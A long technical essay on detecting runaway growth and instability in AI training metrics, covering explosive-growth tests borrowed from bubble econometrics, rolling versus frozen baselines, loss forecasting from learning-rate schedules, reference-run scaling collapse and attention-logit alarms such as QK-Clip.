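The monitor's chance of raising a false alarm at some point is higher than 5 per cent, because a 5 per cent critical value applies to one date and the monitor checks every date. Repeating an ordinary significance test causes the same problem. The supremum test allows for all the checks, but only within a record of fixed length. To get a particular average run length, an engineer would have to simulate long healthy series and raise the threshold until false alarms were rare enough.

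### Levels and logarithms

Suppose a capability doubles every year at a steady rate. Each month's level is 1.06 times the previous one, so a is 1.06 and the series is explosive. Its logarithm follows a straight-line trend, for which a is 1. The analyst's choice between levels and logarithms therefore determines whether steady exponential growth triggers an alarm.

| Growth | Test on levels | Test on logarithms |
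|---|---|---|
| Same amount each month | trend | slowing |
| Same percentage each month | explosive | trend |
| Rising percentage each month | explosive | explosive |

Many measures of AI progress already grow exponentially, so a test on their raw values would raise an alarm even when the percentage growth rate is constant. A test on their logarithms responds only when that rate is rising.

When the logarithm of a series grows explosively, the series itself grows extremely fast. Phillips and colleagues imagine a share index priced 10 per cent above its true value, a gap of 0.095 in natural logarithms. If this logarithmic gap grows by 4 per cent a month, it reaches 1.00 after 60 months, when the index is priced at about 2.7 times its true value. After another 18 months at that rate, the index would be priced at more than seven times its true value.

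The growth need not follow the equation exactly. Any curve that bends upwards changes by more where it is higher, so the regression gives a positive b. Ord's example, with monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent, has no singularity but would still look explosive in logarithms, so estimating a date for a singularity requires a separate model.

Steady growth in the logarithms can still cause false alarms if the analyst uses the wrong critical value. The critical value of −0.08 applies to a random walk with no trend. When a strong trend dominates the noise, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds −0.08 about 53 per cent of the time. The correct 5 per cent critical value is then 1.64. Skrobotov reports advice to compare the statistic with both the weak-trend and strong-trend critical values. For a capability indicator that has grown exponentially for years,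 the strong-trend value is safer.

### What the tests found in share prices

Phillips and colleagues tested the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, using 389 monthly values from February 1973 to June 2005. They adjusted the prices for inflation and took logarithms. An ordinary right-tailed test on the whole record showed no significant explosive growth, but the largest statistic from the expanding windows was significant at the 1 per cent level.

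The test dates the start of explosive growth to June 1995, 18 months before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, used the phrase "irrational exuberance", and almost five years before the index peaked in March 2000. The test statistic peaked in February 2000 and stayed above its critical value until July 2001. Starting the data in 1990 instead of 1973 gave the same start date but moved the end to October 2000. Dividends were never explosive, so they cannot explain the boom by themselves.

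The date of this warning depends heavily on the method. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, applied the flexible-window test to inflation-adjusted Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2005. Their test statistic was 2.199, barely above the 5 per cent critical value of 2.175. They found one isolated signal in May 1996 and a main episode from November 1999 to March 2000. Someone waiting for the main episode would have had four months' warning of the peak instead of almost five years.

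Moving the starting point matters more over longer records. Phillips and colleagues ran both tests on the ratio of prices to dividends for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1871 to 2010. The flexible-window test detected the crash of 1929, the post-war boom of 1954, the crash of October 1987, the dot-com boom and the subprime mortgage crisis. The expanding-window test found only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis.

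Several of these episodes are crashes. Turning a series upside down reverses the sign of both its level and its changes, so b stays the same and the test gives the same result for an accelerating rise and an accelerating fall. A training loss that dropped faster and faster because the model had learned something useful would trigger the same alarm as a loss that was growing explosively. A monitor would have to check the direction separately.

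### False alarms from a new technology

Prices can grow explosively without a bubble. Phillips and colleagues show that this can happen when the rate at which investors discount future dividends changes. Chen and colleagues study a different cause, the spread of a major new technology.

In their model, dividends normally grow at a steady average rate. The technology adds a temporary boost, δ, which rises from zero as companies adopt it, peaks, and falls back to zero once adoption is complete. The level of dividends therefore follows an S-curve up to a permanently higher path. Investors know that the boost is coming and pay for it in advance. Its contribution to the logarithm of the price is

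T(t) = δ(t + 1) + ρ δ(t + 2) + ρ² δ(t + 3) + …

Here ρ is a discount factor, about 0.97 a year for American shares. The sum also obeys a simple rule:

T(t) = (T(t − 1) − δ(t)) / ρ

Before adoption starts, δ is zero, so T grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3 per cent a year. In the same model, a rational bubble (the part of the price that investors pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price) is also expected to grow by a factor of 1/ρ, so no test for explosive growth in prices can distinguish justified anticipation from a bubble during this phase.

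After adoption starts, the false signal depends on how T curves. Chen and colleagues prove that b would tend to zero if T rose linearly, but is positive when T curves upward. Removing a linear trend from the data first therefore doesn't solve the problem.

They then simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble, using settings based on post-war American shares. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the flexible-window test indicated explosive growth in 93 per cent of samples when applied to the logarithm of prices with a linear trend removed, and in every sample when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. But the size of the distortion depends on the settings. In one variant, the false-alarm rate for the ratio was 10.4 per cent, rising to 29.0 per cent when investors were uncertain about the technology and learned about it from news.

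The proposed correction is to estimate the technology's contribution, subtract it and test what is left. In simulations where the contribution is known exactly, this returns the false-alarm rate to its nominal level. For the dot-com period, Chen and colleagues estimated the contribution from productivity, investment in information technology and patents. They fitted the relationship between these measures and share prices on data from 1975 to 1990, which they assumed contained no bubble, and extended it to 2005.

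The correction removed the May 1996 signal and shortened the main episode to December 1999–March 2000. For the 2020–2025 rise in AI-related shares, the corrected test detected no significant explosive growth in the overall index, although signals remained for Tesla and Apple.

The dot-com result is the more convincing of the two, because a boom can raise investment and patenting. If a bubble adds 10 units to the price and its side effects add 6 units to the estimated technology contribution, the subtraction leaves only 4 units for the test to detect. Explosive growth that remains after the subtraction is therefore strong evidence of a bubble, but finding none could mean that the subtraction removed a real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and also report that the fitted relationship was unstable over time in both periods.

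An analyst of AI progress would face the same difficulty. Subtracting the effect of greater computing power would remove growth that needs no feedback loop, but it could also hide some of the growth that the analyst wants to detect. If better AI systems earn more money and their developers spend it on computers, the added computing power is part of the feedback loop.

### Where the tests could help in AI

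Skrobotov lists applications to shares, cryptocurrencies, housing, commodities, exchange rates, art, government debt and the Yugoslav hyperinflation, but none to a training metric. Newer work does cover AI, but as an investment. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) include both window tests in a proposed set of checks on AI-related assets. They warn that such tests can identify explosive prices but cannot prove that investors are irrational. Share prices are also a poor substitute for a capability indicator, since they also move with interest rates and investors' expectations.

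The test is most promising for long, frequently sampled series that grow gradually. If each training step takes ten seconds, a quantity that grows by 2 per cent per step doubles about every six minutes. The test could detect this growth without anyone knowing the quantity's healthy level, and the rolling record of 100 values would cover about 17 minutes. For a gradient norm that doubles at every step, a simple threshold is faster and easier to maintain.

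The engineer would have to recalibrate the test even on long series. The standard critical values assume that healthy data follow a random walk and that the noise stays constant in size, and a training loss meets neither assumption. Skrobotov cites work showing that the expanding-window test gives false alarms when the noise has long memory (shocks fade very slowly) and when the trend changes abruptly, as it easily could after a change in the learning rate or the mix of training data. Critical values simulated from the logs of healthy runs would be more reliable than published ones. Skrobotov also reviews versions of the tests for noise whose size changes over time.

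A dozen model releases are too few for this test. The rule gives a minimum window of six releases, which leaves five changes for estimating both c and b. The regression also treats the gaps between releases as equal, which they are not, and random errors in the scores push the estimate of a downwards. With a new record every ten weeks, even six records take about a year to accumulate. Filling the gaps with interpolated daily values would make things worse, because a smooth curve through the scores adds no information and can bend upwards where the real series did not.

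## Setting a baseline for a run that changes by design

A metric's normal range shifts during a training run as the model learns and as engineers adjust the learning rate, replace the training data and lengthen the texts. A detector with a fixed baseline gives false alarms at many of these planned changes. Others move the metric well away from the alarm limit, and the detector can then miss real growth.

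### What moves the metrics of a healthy run

Most schedules start the learning rate near zero, raise it to a peak over the first few hundred or thousand steps (warm-up) and lower it later (decay). Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compared several schedules and found that the curves of the gradient norm and the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) have much the same shape as the learning rate curve. Warm-up is an exception, because the gradient norm is usually high in the first steps, when the learning rate is still low.

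Several parts of a training run often change at once. Between the two phases of the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining, the K2 Team changed the data mix, discarded the optimiser's running averages and repeated the warm-up over 1,000 steps, and the loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. The 1.10 figure is an average over the first 100 steps of the second phase, when the learning rate was at most a tenth of its peak. The weights had probably hardly moved, so most of the jump must have come from the new data. Later in training, the loss dropped just as abruptly. *K2-Horizon* reports an average of 0.65 at the end of a stage with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 0.51 at the start of the next stage, which had texts of up to 128,000.

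In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so the data change whenever the policy does. Learning can also be abrupt. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly starts to solve new ones.

The table shows how a naive detector responds if its baseline is the average of some earlier healthy steps.

| Change | Effect on a healthy run | Response of a naive detector |
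|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up | gradient norm starts high, then falls | a baseline from these steps is too high, so the detector misses later growth |
| Learning-rate decay | loss falls faster | a change alarm if it watches both directions; otherwise none, and a limit that is now too loose |
| Second warm-up | loss rises for a while | false alarm |
| New data mix | loss jumps up or down | constant false alarms, or a loose limit |
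| Longer texts | loss usually drops | no alarm, and a loose limit |
| Batch four times as large | random error in the gradient halves | no alarm, and a loose limit |
| Policy generating its own data | reward, entropy and gradient norm drift | more and more false alarms |
| Grokking | test accuracy leaps | a correct alarm about a harmless change |

The batch-size row covers only the immediate effect. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that changing the batch-size or learning-rate schedule can also alter how fast the loss falls, which shifts the entire loss curve after the change.

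### Why a rolling baseline misses steady growth

A rolling baseline recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the most recent values, often the last 100. It is popular because it adapts automatically to every change in the table, but it also adapts to runaway growth.

A three-sigma rule raises an alarm when a value is three standard deviations above the mean of, say, the last 100 values. If a metric rises in a straight line with no noise, the rule never fires once the rise fills that window, however steep it is. Suppose the metric rises by 1 at every step and the last 100 values are 1 to 100. Their mean is 50.5 and their standard deviation is 28.9, so the next value, 101, is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the metric rose by 1,000 per step instead, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both be 1,000 times larger, and their ratio would still be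 about 1.7.

The rule can fire at the beginning of a rise, while the window still consists mostly of flat values. If a flat metric with a standard deviation of 1 starts to rise by 1 per step, the alarm sounds from about the fourth step of the rise to about the thirtieth. It then stops even though the metric is climbing as fast as before, and an engineer could easily mistake this for a recovery.

Exponential growth triggers the rule only if the metric grows by at least 3.9 per cent per step, or nearly fifty-fold within the window. At 2 per cent per step, each new value stays about 2.4 standard deviations above the window's mean, so the rule doesn't fire even as the metric grows a millionfold in 700 steps, which takes less than two hours at ten seconds per step. Taking logarithms makes this worse, because exponential growth then becomes a linear ramp, which never triggers the rule.

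Other rolling rules have the same weakness to different degrees. *CAST* (2026), a paper on a method for limiting weight updates, counts a spike whenever the gradient norm exceeds twice its median over the previous 100 steps. The table compares this rule with the three-sigma rule and the K2 Team's rule for loss spikes.

| Rule | Next value on a noise-free ramp | Exponential growth within one window needed for an alarm |
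|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations above the mean | about 1.7 | nearly 50-fold |
| K2 Team: five robust standard deviations above the median | about 0.7 | about 55-fold |
| *CAST*: twice the median | at most 2.0 times | about 4-fold |

The *CAST* rule detects exponential growth much better because it compares the new value with the metric's level instead of its spread, which growth inflates. However, it does not account for how noisy the metric normally is. A gradient norm that often doubles by chance would trigger it constantly, while one that normally varies by 1 per cent could rise by 90 per cent without an alarm.

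A longer window also helps. The K2 Team's window covers 1 per cent of the run, or 4,500 steps in a run of 450,000. Over that many steps, growth of only 0.09 per cent per step compounds to 55-fold. But a window that long takes hours to adapt to a new data mix.

### What freezing the baseline costs

rlwatch, an open-source monitor for reinforcement learning, uses a rolling baseline for the KL divergence but a frozen one for the gradient norm. It calculates the mean and standard deviation when its 100-step window first fills and then keeps them for the rest of the run. By default, it gives a warning at three standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at four and a half. The documentation page *Gradient norm spike* explains that gradient norms grow slowly in most healthy runs, and that a rolling baseline would follow this growth and stop reporting real spikes.

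On a noise-free ramp, the next value on the trend is 1.7 standard deviations above the rolling mean, and the limit is 3. A sudden spike therefore has to exceed the trend by about 36 steps' worth of growth to trigger the rolling rule.

According to the documentation, a frozen baseline gives false alarms late in long runs, after the model has legitimately changed, but this is a much milder problem than missing a real explosion. How mild depends on the length of the run. Suppose the first 100 gradient norms average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the healthy average then rises by 0.01 every 100 steps. After 3,000 steps, the average reaches the three-sigma limit of 1.3. At that point, about half of healthy steps set off a warning. A CUSUM detector would become useless much sooner, because after 500 steps the baseline is half a standard deviation too low and false alarms come about every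 38 steps.

The documentation suggests a higher threshold for these late false alarms. It recommends a rolling baseline when the engineer expects a large shift in the gradient norm, for example at a new stage of a curriculum, and wants the detector to adapt to it. In pretraining, when the baseline is frozen also matters. The K2-Horizon flagship's first warm-up lasted 4,500 steps, so a baseline frozen after the first 100 or so would reflect unusually high gradients.

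### Forecasting the loss from the schedule

A better baseline for a planned change would predict its effect in advance. Tissue and colleagues propose a formula for the validation loss at step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

L₀, A, α and C are constants that the analyst fits to earlier runs. S₁ is the sum of all learning rates so far, which roughly measures how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures the effect of learning-rate cuts, which act gradually. At every step the software multiplies a running quantity m by 0.999 and adds the latest cut, and S₂ is the sum of all the values of m. A cut takes about 700 steps to have half its effect, so a monitor has to allow for a change in the learning rate long after it happens.

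Tissue and colleagues fitted the constants to two runs of 20,000 steps with a 594-million-parameter model, which gave

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

With a constant learning rate of 0.0002, the formula gives a loss of 2.840 at step 18,000 and 2.828 at step 20,000. If the learning rate instead falls steadily to zero over those 2,000 steps, the final loss is 2.787. The loss falls more than four times as far with decay, so an alarm limit suited to the constant schedule would be 0.04 too high. When the learning rate rises again, S₂ shrinks and the formula predicts a rise in the loss even in a healthy run.

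The same constants predicted whole loss curves for runs of 60,000 steps under schedules not used in the fit, some with repeated warm-ups, with an average error of about 0.2 per cent. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, used a more flexible formula in which the benefit of each cut in the learning rate levels off according to a power law. They fitted it to three runs of at most 24,000 steps and predicted others of up to 72,000. The average error in the loss was 0.0039 for a model with 25 million parameters, 0.0038 for 100 million and 0.0053 for 400 million, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for an earlier formula, the Momentum Law.

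The monitor then tracks the residual, which is the observed loss minus the forecast. Quality-control engineers have long used this idea, drawing alarm limits parallel to a fitted line when they expect the average to change. In the fault-injection run from *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, the weight updates had already left their baseline while the loss and gradient norm were still decreasing. An upper limit on the loss cannot trigger an alarm at that point, but a limit on the residual can if the loss is falling more slowly than forecast.

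A forecast error of only 0.005 is enough to affect a sensitive detector. On the K2-Horizon flagship, a spike from 0.89 to 1.07 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which was therefore about 0.012. If a forecast for that run were 0.005 too low, the residual would be off by 0.4 standard deviations, possibly for thousands of steps. CUSUM would treat the error as a lasting shift and give a false alarm at least every hundred steps. It is safer to add a margin for error to the forecast and treat the total as the highest healthy average, which gives an e-detector the upper limit it needs.

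The learning rate alone also isn't always enough to make a good forecast. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide it by the overall size of the weights to get an effective learning rate, because the same update has less effect on larger weights. They fitted a loss formula to runs without a particular method for controlling weight size, then applied it to runs with that method. The error was 12.9 times larger with the plain learning rate than with the effective one.

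If a fault makes the weights grow, a forecast that uses their measured size will include some of the damage in the expected loss. The monitor should therefore use the weight size from a healthy run or have a separate alarm on the measured size.

### Using another run as the baseline

The most direct baseline is a second run with the same settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, pairs of runs had the same starting weights, data order and effective learning rate, but different learning rates and weight sizes. Across 26 comparisons, the median gap in loss was 0.0025 and none reached 0.005. In their most-tested setting, the average gap was 0.011 when only the random starting weights changed and 0.016 when only the data order changed. A reference run is therefore much more precise if it processes the same batches in the same order, because a hard batch then raises both losses at the same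 step.

Nobody trains a frontier model twice just to monitor it, so the reference usually has to be a smaller model. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to put models of different sizes on one curve. If x is the fraction of training completed, they plot

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Here L₀ estimates the loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long the training. The formula expresses the part of the loss above L₀ as a multiple of that part's value at the end of training. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on chess games and generated images. The models had about 10 to 80 million parameters, and larger ones trained for longer, in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The models' rescaled loss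 curves nearly coincided, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different model sizes differed less from each other than repeated runs of one size did, for up to the last half of training. This is possible because a run's late losses share much of the same random variation, and dividing by the run's final loss cancels that shared variation. This close match, called collapse, is also sensitive to poor settings. Training larger chess models for too long made their final losses only slightly worse but visibly separated the curves.

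During a run, though, nobody knows the final loss. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the new curve with their smallest model's curve between 25 and 50 per cent of training. They divide the loss by its final value without first subtracting L₀, which worked better in their experiments. The loss curves of their language models, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, collapse onto one another if three things match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the fraction of the run over which the optimiser in effect averages its updates.

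Bergsma and colleagues used the method to trace a fault in one of their own runs. The training loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model rose visibly only after 90 per cent of training, and only when the curve was smoothed. They compared it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model and found that the trouble had begun at about 60 per cent, some 126 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. This led them to a numerical fault in the code that calculates the loss, which appeared only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. They fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, and the new run followed the reference closely.

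The 60 per cent figure was found in hindsight. A live alarm would have come later, once the gap was large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation. The alignment would also miss a fault that raised the loss by 1 per cent throughout the alignment period, because the estimated final loss would also rise by 1 per cent, leaving no residual. Some departures are harmless. In the longest-trained group, the larger models' training loss improved more than expected late in training, while the loss on held-out data stayed as projected.

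*K2-Horizon* reports a similar collapse at much larger scale, in four models of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters trained on 22 trillion tokens. The four do not include the flagship model, whose data changed halfway through training. Bergsma and colleagues list how such changes affect collapse as an open question.

A reference run is probably less useful in reinforcement learning, because two policies soon generate different training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises engineers to set alarm limits before the run starts. It describes a steady slide in token entropy from about 0.4 towards 0.05 as a sign that the policy is about to lose its variety. It also claims that most failed runs show warnings of this kind 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Runaway growth cannot shift fixed limits, but the right values will differ between models and tasks.

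### Dependence between successive values

Subtracting a good forecast removes the trend, but the residuals may still depend on one another. Suppose each residual equals half the previous one plus independent noise, so the correlation between successive residuals (the autocorrelation) is 0.5. The variance of a long sum of these residuals is then three times what it would be for independent values with the same spread, since (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3.

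This strongly affects CUSUM, which adds up successive values. With a threshold of 5 and the tripled variance, Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of 30 to 40 steps instead of about 940, or a false alarm every five or six minutes at ten seconds per step. Raising the threshold to about 14 restores the original false alarm rate but increases the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 steps to about 25.

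An engineer can instead subtract half the previous residual from each new one, which leaves only the fresh noise. This makes the false-alarm calculations valid again but does not recover the lost detection speed. A lasting shift of 1 becomes a shift of 0.5 after the first value, while the standard deviation of the noise shrinks only to 0.87. The shift is then 0.58 standard deviations, and each value provides a third as much evidence as before.

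Smoothing makes independent values correlated. Averages over the last 100 steps are easier to read, but two successive averages share 99 of their 100 values, so their correlation is 0.99. A threshold meant for independent values is therefore not valid for the smoothed curve.

It is best to estimate the dependence coefficient on healthy runs and then keep it fixed. If the software keeps re-estimating it during the run, it may fit the runaway growth. For example, a metric that grows by 2 per cent per step fits the equation y(t) = 1.02 × y(t − 1) perfectly, so the residuals would contain only noise. The warning sign is the estimate of 1.02 itself, which is what tests for explosive growth check for.

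### Heavy tails

A single extreme value can disable a rolling baseline for as long as it stays in the window. The median loss spike in the K2-Horizon flagship's first phase peaked at about 17 robust standard deviations, and the largest at about 950. Suppose a 100-step window contains 99 ordinary values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, plus one value of 17. The window's standard deviation is then almost 2, and the three-sigma limit rises from 3 to about 6. If the extreme value is 950 instead, the limit rises to 293, and the detector would miss almost anything for the next 100 steps.

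Medians avoid this, so the K2 Team uses them for both the level and the spread. They fail only when about half the window is abnormal. The K2 Team also treats a spike as a single episode until the loss has stayed below two robust standard deviations for three steps in a row, so that one disturbance doesn't trigger repeated alarms.

However, robust limits don't make extreme values rarer. Half of the spikes in that phase lasted four steps or fewer, and an alarm that requires five high values in a row wouldn't go off for most of those short spikes. The delay this adds to detecting runaway growth is reasonable if the metric takes many steps to double. If it doubles at every step, it will grow 16-fold between the first high value and the fifth.

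### Resetting after a planned change

When engineers change the data or the text length, they need a new baseline before there are any new values to calculate it from. They can get a first estimate by running the last checkpoint on a sample of the new data without updating the weights. If the checkpoint's loss on the new data is 1.10, a loss of 1.10 at the first step is normal and a loss of 1.30 is not. They should also reset the detector's accumulated evidence, since it was measured against the old baseline.

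The baseline estimate improves as more healthy values arrive. An average of 100 independent values, collected in about 17 minutes at ten seconds per step, is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the baseline is that much too low, Siegmund's formula gives CUSUM an average run length of about 415 instead of 940. Until the baseline settles, a crude fixed limit can at least catch a collapse.

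*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the day-to-day running of reinforcement learning, recommends storing configuration changes with the metrics and notes that similar changes in reward or entropy can have different causes. With this record, the software can limit baseline resets to configuration changes that are expected to move the metric.

Restarting a run on different computers should not affect training, so it should never trigger a reset of the baseline. The fault Bergsma and colleagues describe began at such a restart. A monitor that reset its baseline there would have treated the faulty run as normal and missed the fault.

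The baseline should not reset automatically after an unplanned change, but a rolling window adapts to any change, whether or not anyone has approved it. On one discarded branch of the K2-Horizon flagship's run, the loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps, when its normal level was about 0.9. A 100-step window would have contained only these high values before the excursion ended. One precaution is to exclude values that set off an alarm from the baseline until an engineer has checked them.

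Another option is to leave a gap between the window and the newest value. With a 100-step window and a gap of 37 steps, the next value on a noise-free ramp is just over three standard deviations above the window's mean, so the three-sigma rule fires. But it fires on every such ramp, including a gradient norm that drifts upwards because the model is learning. An engineer can't tell healthy growth from runaway growth from the metric's past values alone, and also needs a forecast, a reference run or a record of how fast the metric drifted in earlier healthy runs. With such a record, the engineer can let the baseline rise with the metric, but no faster than the fastest healthy drift, so that any quicker growth accumulates in the residual.

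## Monitoring loss, gradients and attention values in pretraining

In pretraining, an alarm on one of the model's internal values can go off long before an alarm on the loss, but only if the engineer knows which value to watch and what level is dangerous for that model.

### How the growth sustains itself

In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. For every pair of tokens, the model computes a list of numbers from the later token (the query) and another from the earlier one (the key), multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, after scaling, is the attention logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives attention shares that add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads that do this separately.

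Suppose two earlier tokens have logits of 10 and 9, so they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. If the query and key weights grow until the logits are 100 and 90, the first token receives 99.995 per cent. Attention is then saturated, and hardly any gradient passes back through the softmax. Attention also becomes more sensitive to weight updates. An update that raises the second logit by 15 per cent would move that token's share from 27 to 59 per cent in the first case, and from almost nothing to 97 per cent in the second. Gradients are therefore tiny most of the time and very large near a tie. The gradient for the query is also proportional to the key, so growth in one leads to larger updates of the other.

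Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, can turn a burst of large gradients into oversized steps. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, often called the variance estimate. This normally keeps the step near or below the learning rate, but the variance estimate responds slowly when gradients suddenly grow. Suppose a gradient has alternated between 1 and −1 and then stays at 10. If each update keeps 90 per cent of the old gradient average and 99.9 per cent of the old variance estimate, the step after 20 updates is 5.1 times the learning rate. If each update kept only 95 per cent of the old variance estimate, the step would be 1.1 times the learning rate. *K2-V2* lists this lag, along with aggressive learning-rate schedules, as a frequent cause of loss spikes.

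### Spikes, slow growth and divergence

A model with two weights can produce both a spike that recovers and a run that never recovers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such a model with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The curvature of this loss is w₁² + w₂² near its minima, and plain gradient descent overshoots by a growing amount when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. The table starts from w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.26, where the curvature is about 16.

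| Learning rate | Loss at the start | After 4 updates | After 6 | After 7 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.45 | 8.4 | 17 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 29 | 650 | 2 million | over 10¹⁷ |

With a learning rate of 0.2, the overshoots move the weights into a flatter region with a curvature of about 2, where the same learning rate is safe. With 0.3, the weights never settle. The loss rises from the first update in both cases, so an early alarm would be justified, but the engineer could not tell from it whether to intervene. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, it is an open question whether the spikes in large pretraining runs work this way.

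A loss can also jump and stay high without exploding. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports such jumps in models of molecules, which did not recover on their own. Training would continue, but the model would never converge.

Slow growth is harder to notice. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) compares two 404-million-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens at different learning rates. Their losses were nearly identical for most of the run, but then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate rose steadily and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike and trace it to the output logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

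Adam tends to push all the output logits in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But training software often uses bfloat16, a compact number format that can represent only every fourth whole number near 1,000. Logits of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,000, so two tokens come out equally likely when one should be 2.7 times as likely as the other.

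In tests with 28-million-parameter models, the output logits grew in every run that used Adam throughout, including one that computed them in 32-bit precision and stayed stable. The rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it seems a better quantity to monitor than logit size. Software can measure this error by computing the same logits in both 32-bit and lower precision.

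### Rewinding and skipping data

The traditional response to a spike is to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that came next. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had more than 20 loss spikes. Each time, the engineers rewound the run and skipped several hundred batches. Replaying the same batches did not reliably cause a spike, which suggested that spikes needed a rare combination of data and optimiser state. On an earlier K2 model with 65 billion parameters, dealing with spikes took 30 extra days and 129 megawatt-hours of electricity.

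Those runs were not compared with identical runs without skipping, so it is unclear how much the skipping helped. In smaller experiments, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well, so a monitor that counted only spikes would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

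*K2-Horizon* reports that engineers and software rolled the flagship run back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. In the first phase, 184 of 267 spikes were on branches that the team later discarded, so the final model's loss curve shows fewer than a third of them. Soon after the repeated spikes near step 199,555, the monitor resumed training from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one let the run continue.

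Spikes also continued beyond the early part of training. In the family's runs with a constant learning rate, between 43 and 67 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the schedule, compared with 91 per cent for the smallest model, whose learning rate decayed. The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate is why spikes continued later in training.

### Attention logits as an early warning

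In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two instabilities of large models in small ones: growing attention logits and diverging output logits. According to *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), they found that the largest attention logit could predict divergence early in training, with a threshold that did not depend on model size. Experiments on small models could therefore help set an alarm threshold for a large run.

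The 2026 study repeated the test and found that the threshold depends on the cause of the divergence. When the learning rate was too high, some runs diverged once the largest logit had passed about 4,000. With noisy training data, the threshold was about 1,800. The logits stayed below 4,000 even at noise levels where every run diverged, so an alarm at 4,000 would have missed all the failures from noisy data. The size of the largest logit does, however, give an engineer a clue to the cause.

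Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) used the threshold to trigger an automatic correction called QK-Clip. The model was trained with Muon, an alternative to Adam that can let attention logits grow large. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another model trained with Muon, describes the rule. If a head's largest logit S exceeds a threshold τ, the software shrinks the head's query and key weights so that the logit is multiplied by τ/S. For a logit of 125 and a threshold of 100, this factor is 0.8. If the queries and keys share the correction equally, each is multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.89. The Motif software checks every ten steps and takes the maximum from a calculation that attention already performs, so the check adds almost no computation.

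*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested several responses to the same alarm in GPT-2-class models trained with a deliberate rounding fault in attention. Its monitor, QK-Guard, averages each query's largest logit over four fixed texts and goes off when any layer's average exceeds 30. It then permanently switches on normalisation, which limits the size of queries and keys.

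Both unguarded runs of the basic model collapsed, with final losses of 10.61 and 9.86. Normalisation rescued all six guarded runs, and a form of QK-Clip applied at the same step rescued both runs that used it, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Neither cutting the learning rate tenfold nor rolling back with reshuffled data and a reset optimiser prevented divergence. In a variant with a different way of encoding word order, the logit average crossed 30 at least 1,500 steps before the collapse, when the loss was still a healthy 3.47. In six further pairs of runs, every unguarded run collapsed after the alarm in its guarded twin, which did not collapse.

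This is unusually good evidence for an early alarm because the paired runs differ only in the intervention. But the faults were artificial, and natural failures may give less warning because standard attention software keeps the affected values in 32-bit precision. The monitor also went off in a run without a fault, but this matters little because runs with normalisation from the start did about as well as the rescued ones. The guard is therefore most useful for a run already under way without normalisation.

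The levels in the table show why an engineer can't simply copy someone else's threshold.

| Setting | Level of the attention logit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Guard | 30 (an average of maxima) | switches on normalisation |
| Kimi K2, and *Motif 3* in main pretraining | 100 | triggers clipping |
| *Motif 3* with texts of 256,000 tokens | 200 | triggers clipping |
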